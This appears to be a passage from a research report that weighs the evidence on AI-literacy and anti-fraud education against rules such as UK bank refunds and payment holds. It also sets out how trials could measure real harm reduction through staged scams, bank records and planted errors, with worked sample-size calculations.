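Warnings shown at the moment of action have better evidence. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* reports an experiment with a fake website that offered free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants, men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site, each saw one of three versions, chosen at random: no warning, a written warning, or the same warning with an animation. The warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. Of the men who saw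 no warning, 60% went on to try to access the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the written warning and 38% of those who saw it with the animation.

This trial measured behaviour and found a large reduction, but it did not involve deepfakes, and some of the men may have gone to another site. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) reports that a new message directing people who searched for this material to therapy slightly reduced repeat searches in the same session, compared with Google's existing warning. Providers of image tools could show similar messages to people who try to undress someone in a photograph, although the makers of nudify apps have little reason to do so.

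Schools have much less evidence to guide them. No published trial seems to have tested whether lessons make pupils less likely to create sexual deepfakes. University College Cork's *Our Intervention* says the researchers have tested their course on adults and university students and plan to try it in secondary schools.

Some school leaders may be reluctant to take part. One teacher told Ringrose and colleagues that leaders at her school feared pupils would "go and use it" if teachers mentioned the technology. Ringrose and colleagues compare this attitude to abstinence teaching, and Tanzanian officials had a similar worry about condoms. Nobody has shown that such lessons prompt pupils to use the technology, but a trial should test for this. But keeping quiet is unlikely to hide the tools, since one of the men in the Australian study found his by searching Google.

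## Can education work as protection for a whole society?

Education alone will probably prevent only a small share of a country's losses from fraud and deception, although a cheap enough lesson can still be worth giving. Rules that make banks and technology companies act can protect people who have never had a lesson. After Britain made banks refund scam victims, losses fell by about a fifth, but it is unclear how much of that fall the rule caused.

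### From one pupil to a population

A trial measures what a lesson does for the people who are offered it. To estimate the effect on a whole population, multiply four shares:

share of harm prevented = reach × retention × change in behaviour × preventable share

Reach is the share of the population that gets the lesson. Retention is the share of those people who remember it when they need it. Among those who remember it, change in behaviour is the share who act differently. The preventable share is the fraction by which their new behaviour reduces the harm they would otherwise have suffered.

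Suppose a campaign teaches people to hang up and call back when a relative rings asking for money. In this made-up example, the campaign reaches 60% of adults, 50% of those reached remember the advice, and 10% of those who remember it start calling back. Calling back prevents only 40% of their losses, because other scams arrive by text message or through fake investment sites. The campaign therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012, or 1.2%, of the country's losses.

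Doubling any of the four figures would double the result, but some have more room to rise than others.

| Factor | Invented value | Harm prevented if it rises by 10 points | Harm prevented if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Retention | 50% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Change in behaviour | 10% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Preventable share | 40% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

On these figures, the change in behaviour matters most because it is the smallest. Campaigns often report how many people they reached, but here even a campaign that reached everyone would prevent only 2% of the harm.

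Some real programmes may do much better. The trial of the telephone game in Uganda measured the combined effect of the last three factors. The share of people who reported losing money was about a fifth lower among those offered the game. If 60% of a population were offered the game and it worked as well for them, about 12% fewer people would lose money. This estimate assumes that people reported their losses accurately and would play without being paid.

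A 1.2% reduction can still be worthwhile. British consumers lost £460 million in 2023 to scams that tricked them into approving a payment, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Preventing 1.2% of that would save about £5.5 million a year. Reaching 60% of Britain's roughly 55 million adults means teaching 33 million people, so the campaign would pay for itself within a year if it cost less than about 17p a person. A text message might cost that little, but a lesson with a teacher would cost more. Learners' time also has a value, and at £10 an hour, 17p covers one minute of it. To pay for itself, a longer lesson would have to change behaviour much more or keep working for years.

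### What the calculation leaves out

If pupils pass on what they learn, a school course can reach many more people than it enrols. The misinformation course in Bihar also improved the judgement of pupils' parents, and Amar and colleagues suggest the parents learned from the homework and handouts their children brought home.

The lessons may also have spread between villages. Across all the villages, the course had no clear effect on awareness of misinformation. But it had a positive effect on awareness and two other outcomes in villages with no comparison village in the same local council area. Where taught and comparison villages shared an area, taught pupils may have talked to pupils in the comparison group, which would make the course look less effective than it was.

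Fraudsters can cancel out some of the benefit by turning to people who have had no lesson, or by making more calls. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 calls a week, half of them to people who have had a lesson. One in 100 untaught people pays, compared with one in 200 taught people. The gang now cheats 7.5 people a week, down from 10 before the lessons. If it makes a third more calls to recover its income, it again cheats 10 people a week, 3.3 of them taught and 6.7 untaught. A trial would correctly show that the lesson halved a person's risk, but the total harm would be the same as before and untaught people would be worse off.

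Extra calls take time, so the gang would probably not recover all its income, although automated calls would help it recover more. The talk about older men in Kenya may also have shifted harm to others, if the men turned to younger girls who had not heard it. Moore (2025) proposes a way for people to protect their bank accounts and expects it to send scammers to other targets at first. But Moore argues that whole types of crime could disappear if enough people used it.

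The benefits may also go mainly to people who need them least. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Media literacy* (2025) reports that British adults are short of time, know little about media literacy and often overestimate their skills, so they are unlikely to sign up for a course. Pupils are easier to reach, but the committee calls the teaching in schools a "postcode lottery". The Bihar course avoided this problem, as its effects did not differ consistently by wealth or caste. However, its staff had visited eligible families at home to invite them, which would cost a national campaign far more than 17p a person.

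False confidence can make a lesson harmful for some people. The Kenyans who read tips about scam messages became more confident without getting better at telling scams from genuine messages. In the invented example, suppose that 10% of those who remember the lesson start calling back, but another 3% become so sure they can recognise a fake voice that they take more risks. If each risk-taker loses as much as each person who calls back saves, the net change in behaviour is 7%, and the campaign prevents 0.84% of losses instead of 1.2%.

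### Making banks pay

A bank can stop a payment even if the customer has forgotten what they were taught. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into approving a payment, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Receiving banks had generally not paid for this kind of fraud before, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for accounts used by criminals.

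Frontier Economics, a consultancy hired by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025.

The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and instead looked at which firms improved most. Among the five that had received the most fraud relative to their size, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by 23% at most. An effective rule would produce this pattern, since the worst firms had the most to lose, but unusually high rates also often fall in the next period whatever firms do. The interviews with banks are better evidence. Banks said the rule had led them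 to hold more suspicious payments, improve their monitoring and set up specialist fraud teams, or to do so sooner.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on payments abroad, which are exempt, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges, which are also exempt, rose too, but they were already growing before the rule.

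The financial case for the rule depends on how much of that increase the rule caused. Banks spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts the full £39 million rise in losses on payments abroad. The result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. However, fraud might have grown without the rule, and these figures exclude the distress that victims avoided.

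Frontier Economics found no sign that refunds made customers careless, and banks rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, because the customer had not been careful enough. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, so it is unlikely to have changed how careful most people are. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about the rule.

### Delaying payments

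Delaying a payment gives the victim time to think and the bank time to intervene. The British government's announcement *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes conditions meant to protect honest customers. A bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud before delaying a payment, must explain how to unblock it, and must compensate the customer for any interest or late fees the delay causes.

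In October 2025, banks in Singapore announced that they might hold or reject payments when someone appeared to be emptying an account quickly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* says a hold lasts 24 hours and can affect genuine payments, so customers should plan urgent ones in advance. Stopping a genuine payment is another kind of false alarm, and it burdens customers who have done nothing wrong.

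Moore suggests letting customers set limits on large transfers before any scam begins. The bank would delay a large transfer and alert a friend or relative. The customer could not override the delay, which is important because a victim who trusts the scammer will try to get around any obstacle. The delay would also inconvenience someone with a real emergency. Moore offers the idea as a proposal, not as a tested measure.

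Across Singapore, scam cases fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell from S$1.1 billion to S$913 million, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026, cases fell by a further 14.4% and losses by 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The police credit several measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.

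With so many changes at once and no comparison group, these figures cannot show which measure worked or whether the payment holds helped. Criminals also adapted. In at least 131 cases in 2025, scammers persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because gold is harder to trace than a bank transfer.

### Authentication, labels, bans and defaults

The case for several other safeguards rests more on how they should work than on any measured fall in harm. With caller authentication, for example, American telephone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to confirm that the caller has the right to use the number on the screen. This makes it harder to imitate a bank's number. But the signature doesn't show whether the caller is honest, so a criminal can still use a cloned voice from his own number.

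Provenance labels record where a picture or video came from and whether someone used AI to make or edit it. A news organisation could use one to prove that its footage is genuine. But many genuine pictures have no label, and people can remove labels by taking a screenshot, so a missing label proves very little. Viewers also have to notice and understand a label. Even then, it may not fully protect them, since many people in the deepfake experiments were still influenced by a video they knew was fake.

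A ban on apps that make fake nudes from people's photographs, such as the EU's, restricts the suppliers, which lessons for possible victims can't do. It should work best against people who are only curious and would give up if a search didn't turn up the app. Someone who wants revenge has more reason to look for a foreign service or run the software on their own computer.

Companies can also change an AI product's default behavior. An assistant could ask for confirmation before it sends money, or show the passage behind each claim in a summary. These defaults reach every user at once, but they need testing as much as lessons do. A feature meant to help people check an answer can instead make them trust it more, as explanations did in one of the experiments on AI advice.

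### Keeping AI out of classrooms

Schools can also try to prevent over-reliance by removing the tool. New York City's public schools have banned AI for pupils up to 8th grade for the 2026–27 school year, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). Los Angeles also announced a moratorium.

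*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York and Los Angeles schools first blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but by August 2023 New York's chancellor had embraced it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. The districts' new limits are too recent to have shown any effect on learning or over-reliance.

A school rule can ensure that pupils write essays without a chatbot in class, but not at home. It may also get in the way of AI literacy lessons. The French workshop had pupils in grades 8 and 9 practise with a chatbot, which New York's ban seems to rule out for grade 8. Schools could still teach lessons that need no computer. If pupils are relying on chatbots before they can write or calculate well, a few years without them may be worth more than a workshop.

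### Who should be responsible

Supporters of AI literacy argue that other protections depend on it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, calls it "the connective tissue of AI governance". The paper argues that without regular, practical training, a person assigned to oversee an AI system does so in name only. This is plausible, although the doctors in Pakistan show that trained people can still miss an AI's errors.

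*Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which act for people instead of only answering their questions. Someone who lets an agent manage her email and bank account needs to know what authority she is giving it. Otherwise her consent means little, and she may not know whom to hold responsible when it makes a bad purchase. A company can limit the agent's spending, but only she can decide how much to allow.

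Opponents reply that teaching individuals lets companies and governments avoid harder choices. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish policies that try to change individuals (the i-frame) from those that change the system people live in (the s-frame). They argue that i-frame policies have had disappointing results and can weaken support for s-frame ones. CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports in *Why Fixing Systems Matters More Than Fixing People* that their later book, *It's on You*, applies the argument to misinformation and other problems.

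Others object to the content of the lessons. *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge* (2026) examines four frameworks, including one from UNESCO and one from the OECD and European Commission. It finds that all four treat the learner as a careful user of AI, and that none seriously considers how the public could help govern it. It also claims that the institutions behind such curricula are typically the ones that build AI, but its own examples come from three international bodies, an American government department and a university. OpenAI does fund AI literacy, which is a better reason for concern.

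There is some evidence that governments prefer teaching to regulation. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found AI literacy activity in 106, but independent oversight bodies in only 28. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds such work, admits that his field has favoured projects that are "measurable, fundable, and less contested", including literacy campaigns.

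The comparison exaggerates the gap, because any literacy activity counts towards the 106, while an oversight body has to be set up and funded. The gap is smaller for official frameworks, which 71 countries have for AI literacy, 55 for children's rights and 39 for workers' rights. The figures also don't show that teaching displaced regulation. Governments may have started with what was cheap, and Britain has both fraud-awareness campaigns and a rule that makes banks reimburse victims.

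In Britain, many people who want more education also want companies to do more. A House of Lords committee says media literacy protects people from harmful content, but it also wants a levy on technology companies to fund independent teaching, and minimum standards for what platforms do themselves. When the Lords debated the committee's report in March 2026, peers said an awareness campaign alone would not counter the harms, and the government rejected the levy (Hansard, *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2026). A committee of MPs has argued that young people and their parents should not be responsible for preventing harm on social media, according to Mondaq's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation*.

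Companies also disagree about which of them should pay. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted complained that the refund rule puts the cost on banks, although much of the fraud starts on online platforms or by phone. The PSR says technology and telecoms firms must also help, and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use to find victims.

The critics are right that responsibility should fall first on whoever can prevent the most harm at the least cost. One bank can delay thousands of suspicious payments, while a campaign has to persuade each customer separately. But a bank can't know whether a woman's son really asked her for money, and no law can check a chatbot's answer for her, so she still needs to know what to do in those cases.

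She also needs to know about the protections she already has. In the 18 months to March 2026, British victims got back 88% of the money they lost to scams that the refund rule covers (PSR, 2026). Yet only about half the victims of such scams ask for a refund, according to the survey that Frontier Economics cites. Telling people they can claim would take one sentence, and the advice would not go out of date as fakes improved.

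## What outcome measures would show a real effect?

The best evidence that AI literacy teaching works would be a randomised trial in which recorded harm, such as money lost from bank accounts, fell without a matching rise in false alarms. Most current instruments measure only how skilled people think they are or what they know. Researchers could measure fraud and over-reliance much better with existing methods. Political deception and sexual deepfakes are harder to measure.

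### Six measures, from weak to strong

Suppose a lesson teaches people to ring back when a relative calls begging for money. The table lists six ways an evaluator could measure the lesson's effect, from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Example | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | People rate how well they could recognise a cloned voice | They feel more capable | Whether they are |
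| Knowledge test | They pick the right response to a suspicious call from a list | They know the advice | Whether they would think of it in time |
| Performance on unseen items | They sort new recordings into real and cloned | They can use the skill when asked | Whether they would use it unprompted, or next year |
| Delayed performance without warning | They receive a staged call six months later | They remember the advice and act on it | Whether they could resist a ruthless criminal |
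| Measured behaviour in daily life | Records show whether they call back before sending money | They have formed a habit | Whether the habit prevents losses |
| Recorded harm | Bank records show how many lost money | They are safer | Which part of the lesson helped |

With the first three measures, people know they are taking a test. The last three also depend on whether they notice the danger.

Recorded harm is the strongest measure only if there are enough cases. In the Tanzanian trial, the results for herpes were clearer than those for HIV because there were more cases. Similarly, staged calls to 1,000 people would be better evidence of whether a lesson worked than bank records showing that six of them had lost money.

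The weaker measures are still worth collecting because they help show whether a programme failed at the teaching step, as the scripted lessons in South Africa did, or at a later one, as in Tanzania.

### What current instruments measure

*MAILS* (2023) introduced the Meta AI Literacy Scale, a self-rating questionnaire. The study drew up 60 questions on AI literacy and 12 on related psychological skills, such as managing emotions, and tested them on 300 German-speaking adults. The questions cover using, understanding, detecting and creating AI, its ethics, and people's confidence that they can learn and solve problems with it. Evaluators can use each part separately, and *Meta AI literacy scale* presents a shorter version.

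Choosing this scale for its convenience can weaken a good trial. The only primary outcome in Falk and Kosse's mentoring trial is a set of four self-ratings from the scale. A mentor might well make a child more confident about everything, and these ratings cannot distinguish that from greater skill with AI.

Most AI literacy measures are self-ratings. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, completed in 2024, found 16 scales, only three of which tested performance. There was no accepted standard to compare the scales against.

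*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055 (interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that don't match its sample size.

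*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found a weak relationship between self-ratings and test scores among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers. Some overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. One reason may be that the two measures covered different things. Teachers rated their skill at using AI for daily tasks, while one test question asked which of four tasks suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A teacher who plans good lessons with AI every week might never have heard of it. A low correlation therefore shows that the two measures are not interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that the test is right and the teacher wrong.

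Knowledge tests have right answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced AICOS, which has 51 questions in its full version and 12 in a later short version. GLAT, the Australian test mentioned earlier, has 20 multiple-choice questions. Verí reports that GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their self-ratings did. That makes GLAT a reasonable choice for a school that has an hour for testing, though nobody has shown that people with high scores suffer less harm.

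Self-report questions about particular habits may work better than questions about general ability. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale has 13 questions, including some on whether people verify AI answers. In a fact-checking exercise with a chatbot, people with higher scores judged claims more accurately. None of the instruments that Verí reviewed covers all the skills people need to supervise an AI agent, which include giving it no more access than its task requires and checking that it has done what it reports.

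Official guidance is stronger on how to design evaluations than on what to measure. The *Evaluation Toolkit* (2023) from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defines impact as a change that a programme caused, not the number of people it reached. It recommends comparison groups, describes randomised trials as among the most robust ways to form them, and suggests following up with participants to see whether a change in behaviour lasts. But in its worked example, an invented charity that teaches young people about misinformation measures success with a quiz at the start and end of a workshop.

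Ofcom's *Evaluation Toolkit* (2024), a companion bank of survey questions, has the same weakness. It lists 24 outcomes for media literacy projects, with indicators of knowledge, attitudes, confidence, skills and behaviour. Many of the "skills" questions ask people to rate themselves from excellent to very poor, and the data on behaviour also come from surveys, though Ofcom encourages evaluators to add objective questions. By February 2026 the bank had grown to 27 outcomes, according to Ofcom's *A toolkit for evaluating media literacy interventions*. These questions are a sensible start for a small charity, but a government about to pay for lessons in every school needs more evidence than they provide.

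### Media and AI literacy in PISA 2029

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the test, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft and may change.

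The draft combines short questions with longer tasks on a simulated computer. In the main example, the pupil plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending story and asks whether it is true. The pupil searches a simulated web, compares several sites, and replies that the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links to the evidence. In other tasks, pupils might have to recognise a phishing email, judge whether an image is AI-generated, or choose what to share with friends.

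This is better than asking pupils whether they check their sources. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that answers to short, abstract questions may "not necessarily correspond to what students would do", so they want to watch pupils at work. But the manager tells pupils which story to check. Outside the test, 15-year-olds have to decide that for themselves, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

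PISA will therefore measure performance on unseen items, the third of the six measures. Its questionnaire may also cover risks and harms pupils have encountered online, but the answers will be self-reported. PISA can't show on its own that lessons work, because countries don't randomly assign pupils to them, and a country with good readers may do well whatever it teaches about AI. Its long tasks would be more useful to evaluators as one outcome in a randomised trial.

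### Staged scams and bank records

For fraud, the closest thing to an objective test is a staged scam, which doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit. Participants agree in advance that researchers may send them harmless imitation scams at some point over the next year or two. The researchers then call or message them and record who agrees to pay, who gives away a code and who checks first. Giving consent may make people more suspicious, but it does so in both groups, so the comparison remains fair.

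With customers' permission, a bank could use its records to report how many people in each group actually lost money to scams. The records would miss losses in cash or gold bars and any that victims were too ashamed to report. A lesson that encourages reporting could even make recorded fraud rise, as complaints did after the Ugandan telephone game. To check for this, the bank could ask a random sample of customers from both groups about unusual payments they had not reported. It should also count the scam payments it blocked, because the scammer had still fooled those customers.

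### Planted errors in AI answers

Many studies of over-reliance count how often people agree with an AI, but agreement is good when the AI is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, found 13 studies that measured how often people accepted wrong advice and eight that measured how often they rejected correct advice. So at least five studies measured the first error but not the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

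An evaluator can measure both by planting errors in an AI's draft alongside true statements that look surprising. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for employers that works this way. A program inserts the errors after the AI replies, because the AI refused when the designers told it to say something false.

Suppose two employees each review a draft with ten errors and ten surprising truths. The first corrects eight errors and wrongly changes one true statement. The second corrects nine errors but also changes six true statements. If the employer counts only corrected errors, the second employee looks better. On d′, the measure of discernment used earlier for the intelligence analysts, the first scores 1.84 and the second only 0.87. (These figures follow Peh and colleagues in adding a half to each count and one to each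 total, since a perfect rate would otherwise make d′ infinite.)

The AI can also do the checking. When Peh and colleagues gave it the source documents, it corrected every planted error in all 15 attempts, so an employee could pass the test by pasting the draft back into the chatbot. That may not matter to an employer who only wants fewer mistakes to reach customers, but a school that wants to know whether pupils can judge an answer themselves has to switch the AI off for part of the test. Peh and colleagues switch it off after candidates hand in their work, then ask them questions about it.

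The test's designers reported trying it almost entirely on simulated candidates, so nobody yet knows whether its scores predict mistakes at work. An office could find out by planting errors in routine drafts months after a course, with the staff's general consent. Someone would have to remove any remaining errors before a draft reached a customer or patient.

### Logged sharing

For political deception, the nearest equivalent is a record of what people actually share. Volunteers could let researchers see their posts for several months, and the researchers could compare the links with fact-checkers' lists. They would also need to read the posts, because some people share a false story to warn others about it. They should count true stories too, since a lesson that made people stop sharing news would look like a success if researchers counted only false stories.

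Counting the false stories people share is a weaker measure than a staged scam. Much of the sharing that matters happens in private WhatsApp groups, where the other members have not agreed to take part. AI-generated items are such a small part of misleading content that a trial would have to count false stories of every kind to have enough cases. Sharing a false story is also not in itself a harm, since it may change nobody's vote, and the measure misses people who believe a story but don't share it.

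### School and helpline reports

Schools, helplines and the services that remove images could count reports of sexual deepfakes. These counts are hard to interpret because a good lesson should make victims more willing to report incidents. Suppose pupils in a group of schools suffer 20 incidents a year and report a quarter of them. After a course, there are 12 incidents a year and pupils report two-thirds of them. Reports rise from five to eight even though incidents fall by 40%.

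An anonymous survey in both the taught and the comparison schools would help separate the two effects. It should ask pupils whether they have seen such an image of a schoolmate as well as whether they have been a victim, because victims don't always know. The survey would have its own bias, since pupils who have just had the lesson may be better at recognising an incident or less willing to admit to causing one. But if reports rose while fewer pupils said they had seen such images, the course would probably be working.

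Evaluators should also record how quickly the school learned of each case, because an early report can stop an image from spreading. They should count incidents separately from victims, because one boy with an app could target a whole class. They should never stage an incident or collect the images.

### False alarms and lost trust

Every trial should report false alarms separately from missed fakes, because how cautious people should be depends on what each error costs as well as on how common fakes are. Peh and colleagues use a standard formula from signal detection theory, which can be written for scams as

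threshold = (real messages ÷ scams) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold for acting on a warning sign is how many times more common the sign must be in scams than in real messages. Suppose a woman receives 99 real messages for every scam, a false alarm costs her £5, and falling for a scam costs her £2,000. The threshold is 99 × 5 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.25, so she should be wary even if the sign is four times more common in real messages. If the two errors were equally harmful, as they might be when judging whether a cat video is fake, the threshold would be 99 and she should rarely act. Counting missed scams and false alarms separately lets readers weigh the errors by their own costs.

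Trials also need to measure whether the lessons make people distrust things that are genuine. A trial of fraud lessons could send people a few real messages from their bank and count how many they ignore. It could also record whether they keep using online payments, as the Ugandan trial did. A deepfake trial could test whether people still believe real footage of a flood, and a trial of a course on over-reliance could record how often staff redo work that the AI got right.

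### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on *p*₁ and *p*₂, the shares with the outcome in the comparison group and the taught group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of finding one by luck if there is none. A trial that assigns whole schools needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many students, to correct for the similarity among schoolmates described earlier.

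To detect the one-year difference in pass rates from the African health lessons (28.7% against 52.6%), a trial would need about 62 students per group if their results were independent (7.84 × (0.205 + 0.249) ÷ 0.239²). But Chesire and colleagues found a correlation of 0.159 between students at the same school, so a trial with 50 students per school would need about 550 per group. The 8,298 students they studied provided only as much information on this outcome as 1,324 unrelated students would have.

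The table compares this with other outcomes. The figures for staged scams and yearly losses are invented, and the last column assumes 50 people in each school or community.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Taught group | People per group, assigned singly | People per group, in clusters of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test after a year | 28.7% | 52.6% | 62 | 550 (ρ = 0.159) |
| Falls for a staged scam | 30% | 20% | 290 | 430 (ρ = 0.01) |
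| Reports losing money in six months (Uganda) | 7.1% | 5.7% | 4,800 | 7,100 (ρ = 0.01) |
| Loses money in a year | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,000 (ρ = 0.01) |

Trials of rare harms must be large mainly because the difference between the groups is small, and the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference. If only half of the taught group attended, and the others gained nothing, a fall from 2% to 1.5% would become a fall to 1.75%. The trial would then need about 46,000 people per group instead of 10,800, even without clusters. Trials also have to allow for dropout. If a trial lost 27% of its participants, as the one-year follow-up of the health lessons did, it would have to recruit about 22,000 people per group to keep 16,000.

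A school can never provide more information than 1/ρ unrelated people, however many students it has. When ρ is 0.01, that limit is 100 people, so a trial that needs 10,800 unrelated people per group needs at least 108 schools per group. Similarly, testing ten students at each of about 15 schools would detect the effect of the health lessons as reliably as testing 50 at each of 11 schools, with far fewer tests to mark.

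Letting people use AI during the test can also hide a lesson's effect. Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the pass rate of someone who submits the AI's answer unchanged. If the floor is *c*, and a share *F* of people can do the human part of the task, the overall pass rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*. Suppose a lesson raises *F* from 30% to 50%. Without AI, a trial needs about 90 people per group to detect this. If the AI's answer passes 60% of the time, the overall rate rises only from 72% to 80%, and the trial needs about 440 per group. Five failed attempts by the AI don't prove that the floor is low, because an AI that passed 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in 20.

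### A model trial

The Botswana trial is a good model for testing both a lesson and who should teach it. Its registration, by Anabwani and Angrist (2021), in *Sex Education*, lists pregnancy as a primary outcome and self-reported sexual behaviour as a secondary one. It also separates three ways a messenger can matter: turning up and passing on the message accurately, being believed, and persuading pupils to act.

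A similar trial of fraud lessons could recruit 348 schools and 50 pupils aged 16 to 18 from each. Researchers would randomly assign 116 schools to lessons from their own teachers, 116 to the same lessons from near-peers, and 116 to equally long lessons on household budgeting. The fraud lessons would take two hours, mostly spent practising how to stop, check and call back. The same trainers would prepare teachers and near-peers, and unannounced visitors would record whether the lessons took place, which would avoid the main doubt about the Botswana result. The budgeting schools would get the fraud lessons after the trial.

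The main outcome would be whether pupils fall for a staged scam. Researchers would test a random half of the pupils after six months and the other half after 18, because a pupil who had been caught once would be warier the next time. Each test would therefore have 2,900 pupils per group, or 25 from each school. If ρ is 0.01, the trial needs about 360 pupils per group to detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who fall for the scam, and about 1,350 to detect a difference between 25% with teachers and 20% with near-peers. It would have enough pupils for both comparisons even if half refused to take part in staged scams. But if ρ is as high as in the health lessons, comparing teachers with near-peers would take about 5,200 per group, so a pilot should measure ρ first.

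Bank records would be a secondary outcome. With 5,800 pupils per group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of pupils who become victims each year from 2% to 1.2%, but not a fall to 1.5%. As with HIV in Tanzania, finding no difference in losses would not prove that the lessons had failed.

For each test, the researchers would make new fakes with the best tools available at the time. All groups would see the same fakes, so the comparison would stay fair even if the later ones were more convincing. Since different pupils take the two tests, the researchers could also reuse some of the old fakes after 18 months. If pupils then did worse on the new fakes but not on the old ones, the likely cause would be better technology rather than forgetting.

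The staged scam should come first at each date and the knowledge test last, because a quiz about scams would remind pupils of the lesson. Ofcom also suggests including questions on skills a course did not teach. If the taught pupils improved on those as well, the lessons might have made them keener to please the researchers rather than better at spotting scams.

Staged scams involve deception, so the researchers would need approval from an independent ethics committee. Pupils, and parents where necessary, would give consent before the lots were drawn, and could withdraw at any time. No call would imitate a real relative or describe an accident. The caller would stop the staged scam before a pupil revealed a full code or sent money, then explain the test and offer help. The bank would supply totals for each school, not the names of victims. These limits would make the trial gentler than real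 fraud, so it could not show how pupils would react to a parent's cloned voice crying for help.

Before the trial begins, the partners should agree what they will do with the results, as the partners in Botswana did in their pre-policy plan, and publish the plan. The Botswana trial ended in September 2016 but wasn't registered until May 2021, so the registration can't show which outcomes the researchers chose in advance. A plan for the fraud trial might look like this.

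| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| After 18 months, staged scams succeed at least 5 points less often, and pupils ignore no more than 3 points more genuine messages | Offer the lessons nationally, using near-peers only if their extra benefit justifies their cost |
| Scams succeed less often, but pupils ignore too many genuine messages | Redesign the lessons and test them again |
| The benefit appears after six months but not after 18 | Add reminders and test again |
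| Only knowledge or self-ratings improve | Do not expand |

The plan must also specify the statistical analysis. Before their trials of the health lessons, Chesire and colleagues decided that the smallest important effect would be a 20-point rise in the pass rate. After a year, one analysis put the rise between 21.1 and 30.0 points, entirely above that threshold. An equally reasonable analysis put it between 17.1 and 32.8 points, a range that includes values below the threshold. In the fraud trial, the partners could require the whole interval for the change in scams to lie below zero and the whole interval for the change in ignored genuine messages to lie below 3 points. If about 10% of pupils ignore genuine messages anyway, the second condition needs about 1,900 pupils per group. The trial would have that many if no more than about a third refused or dropped out.
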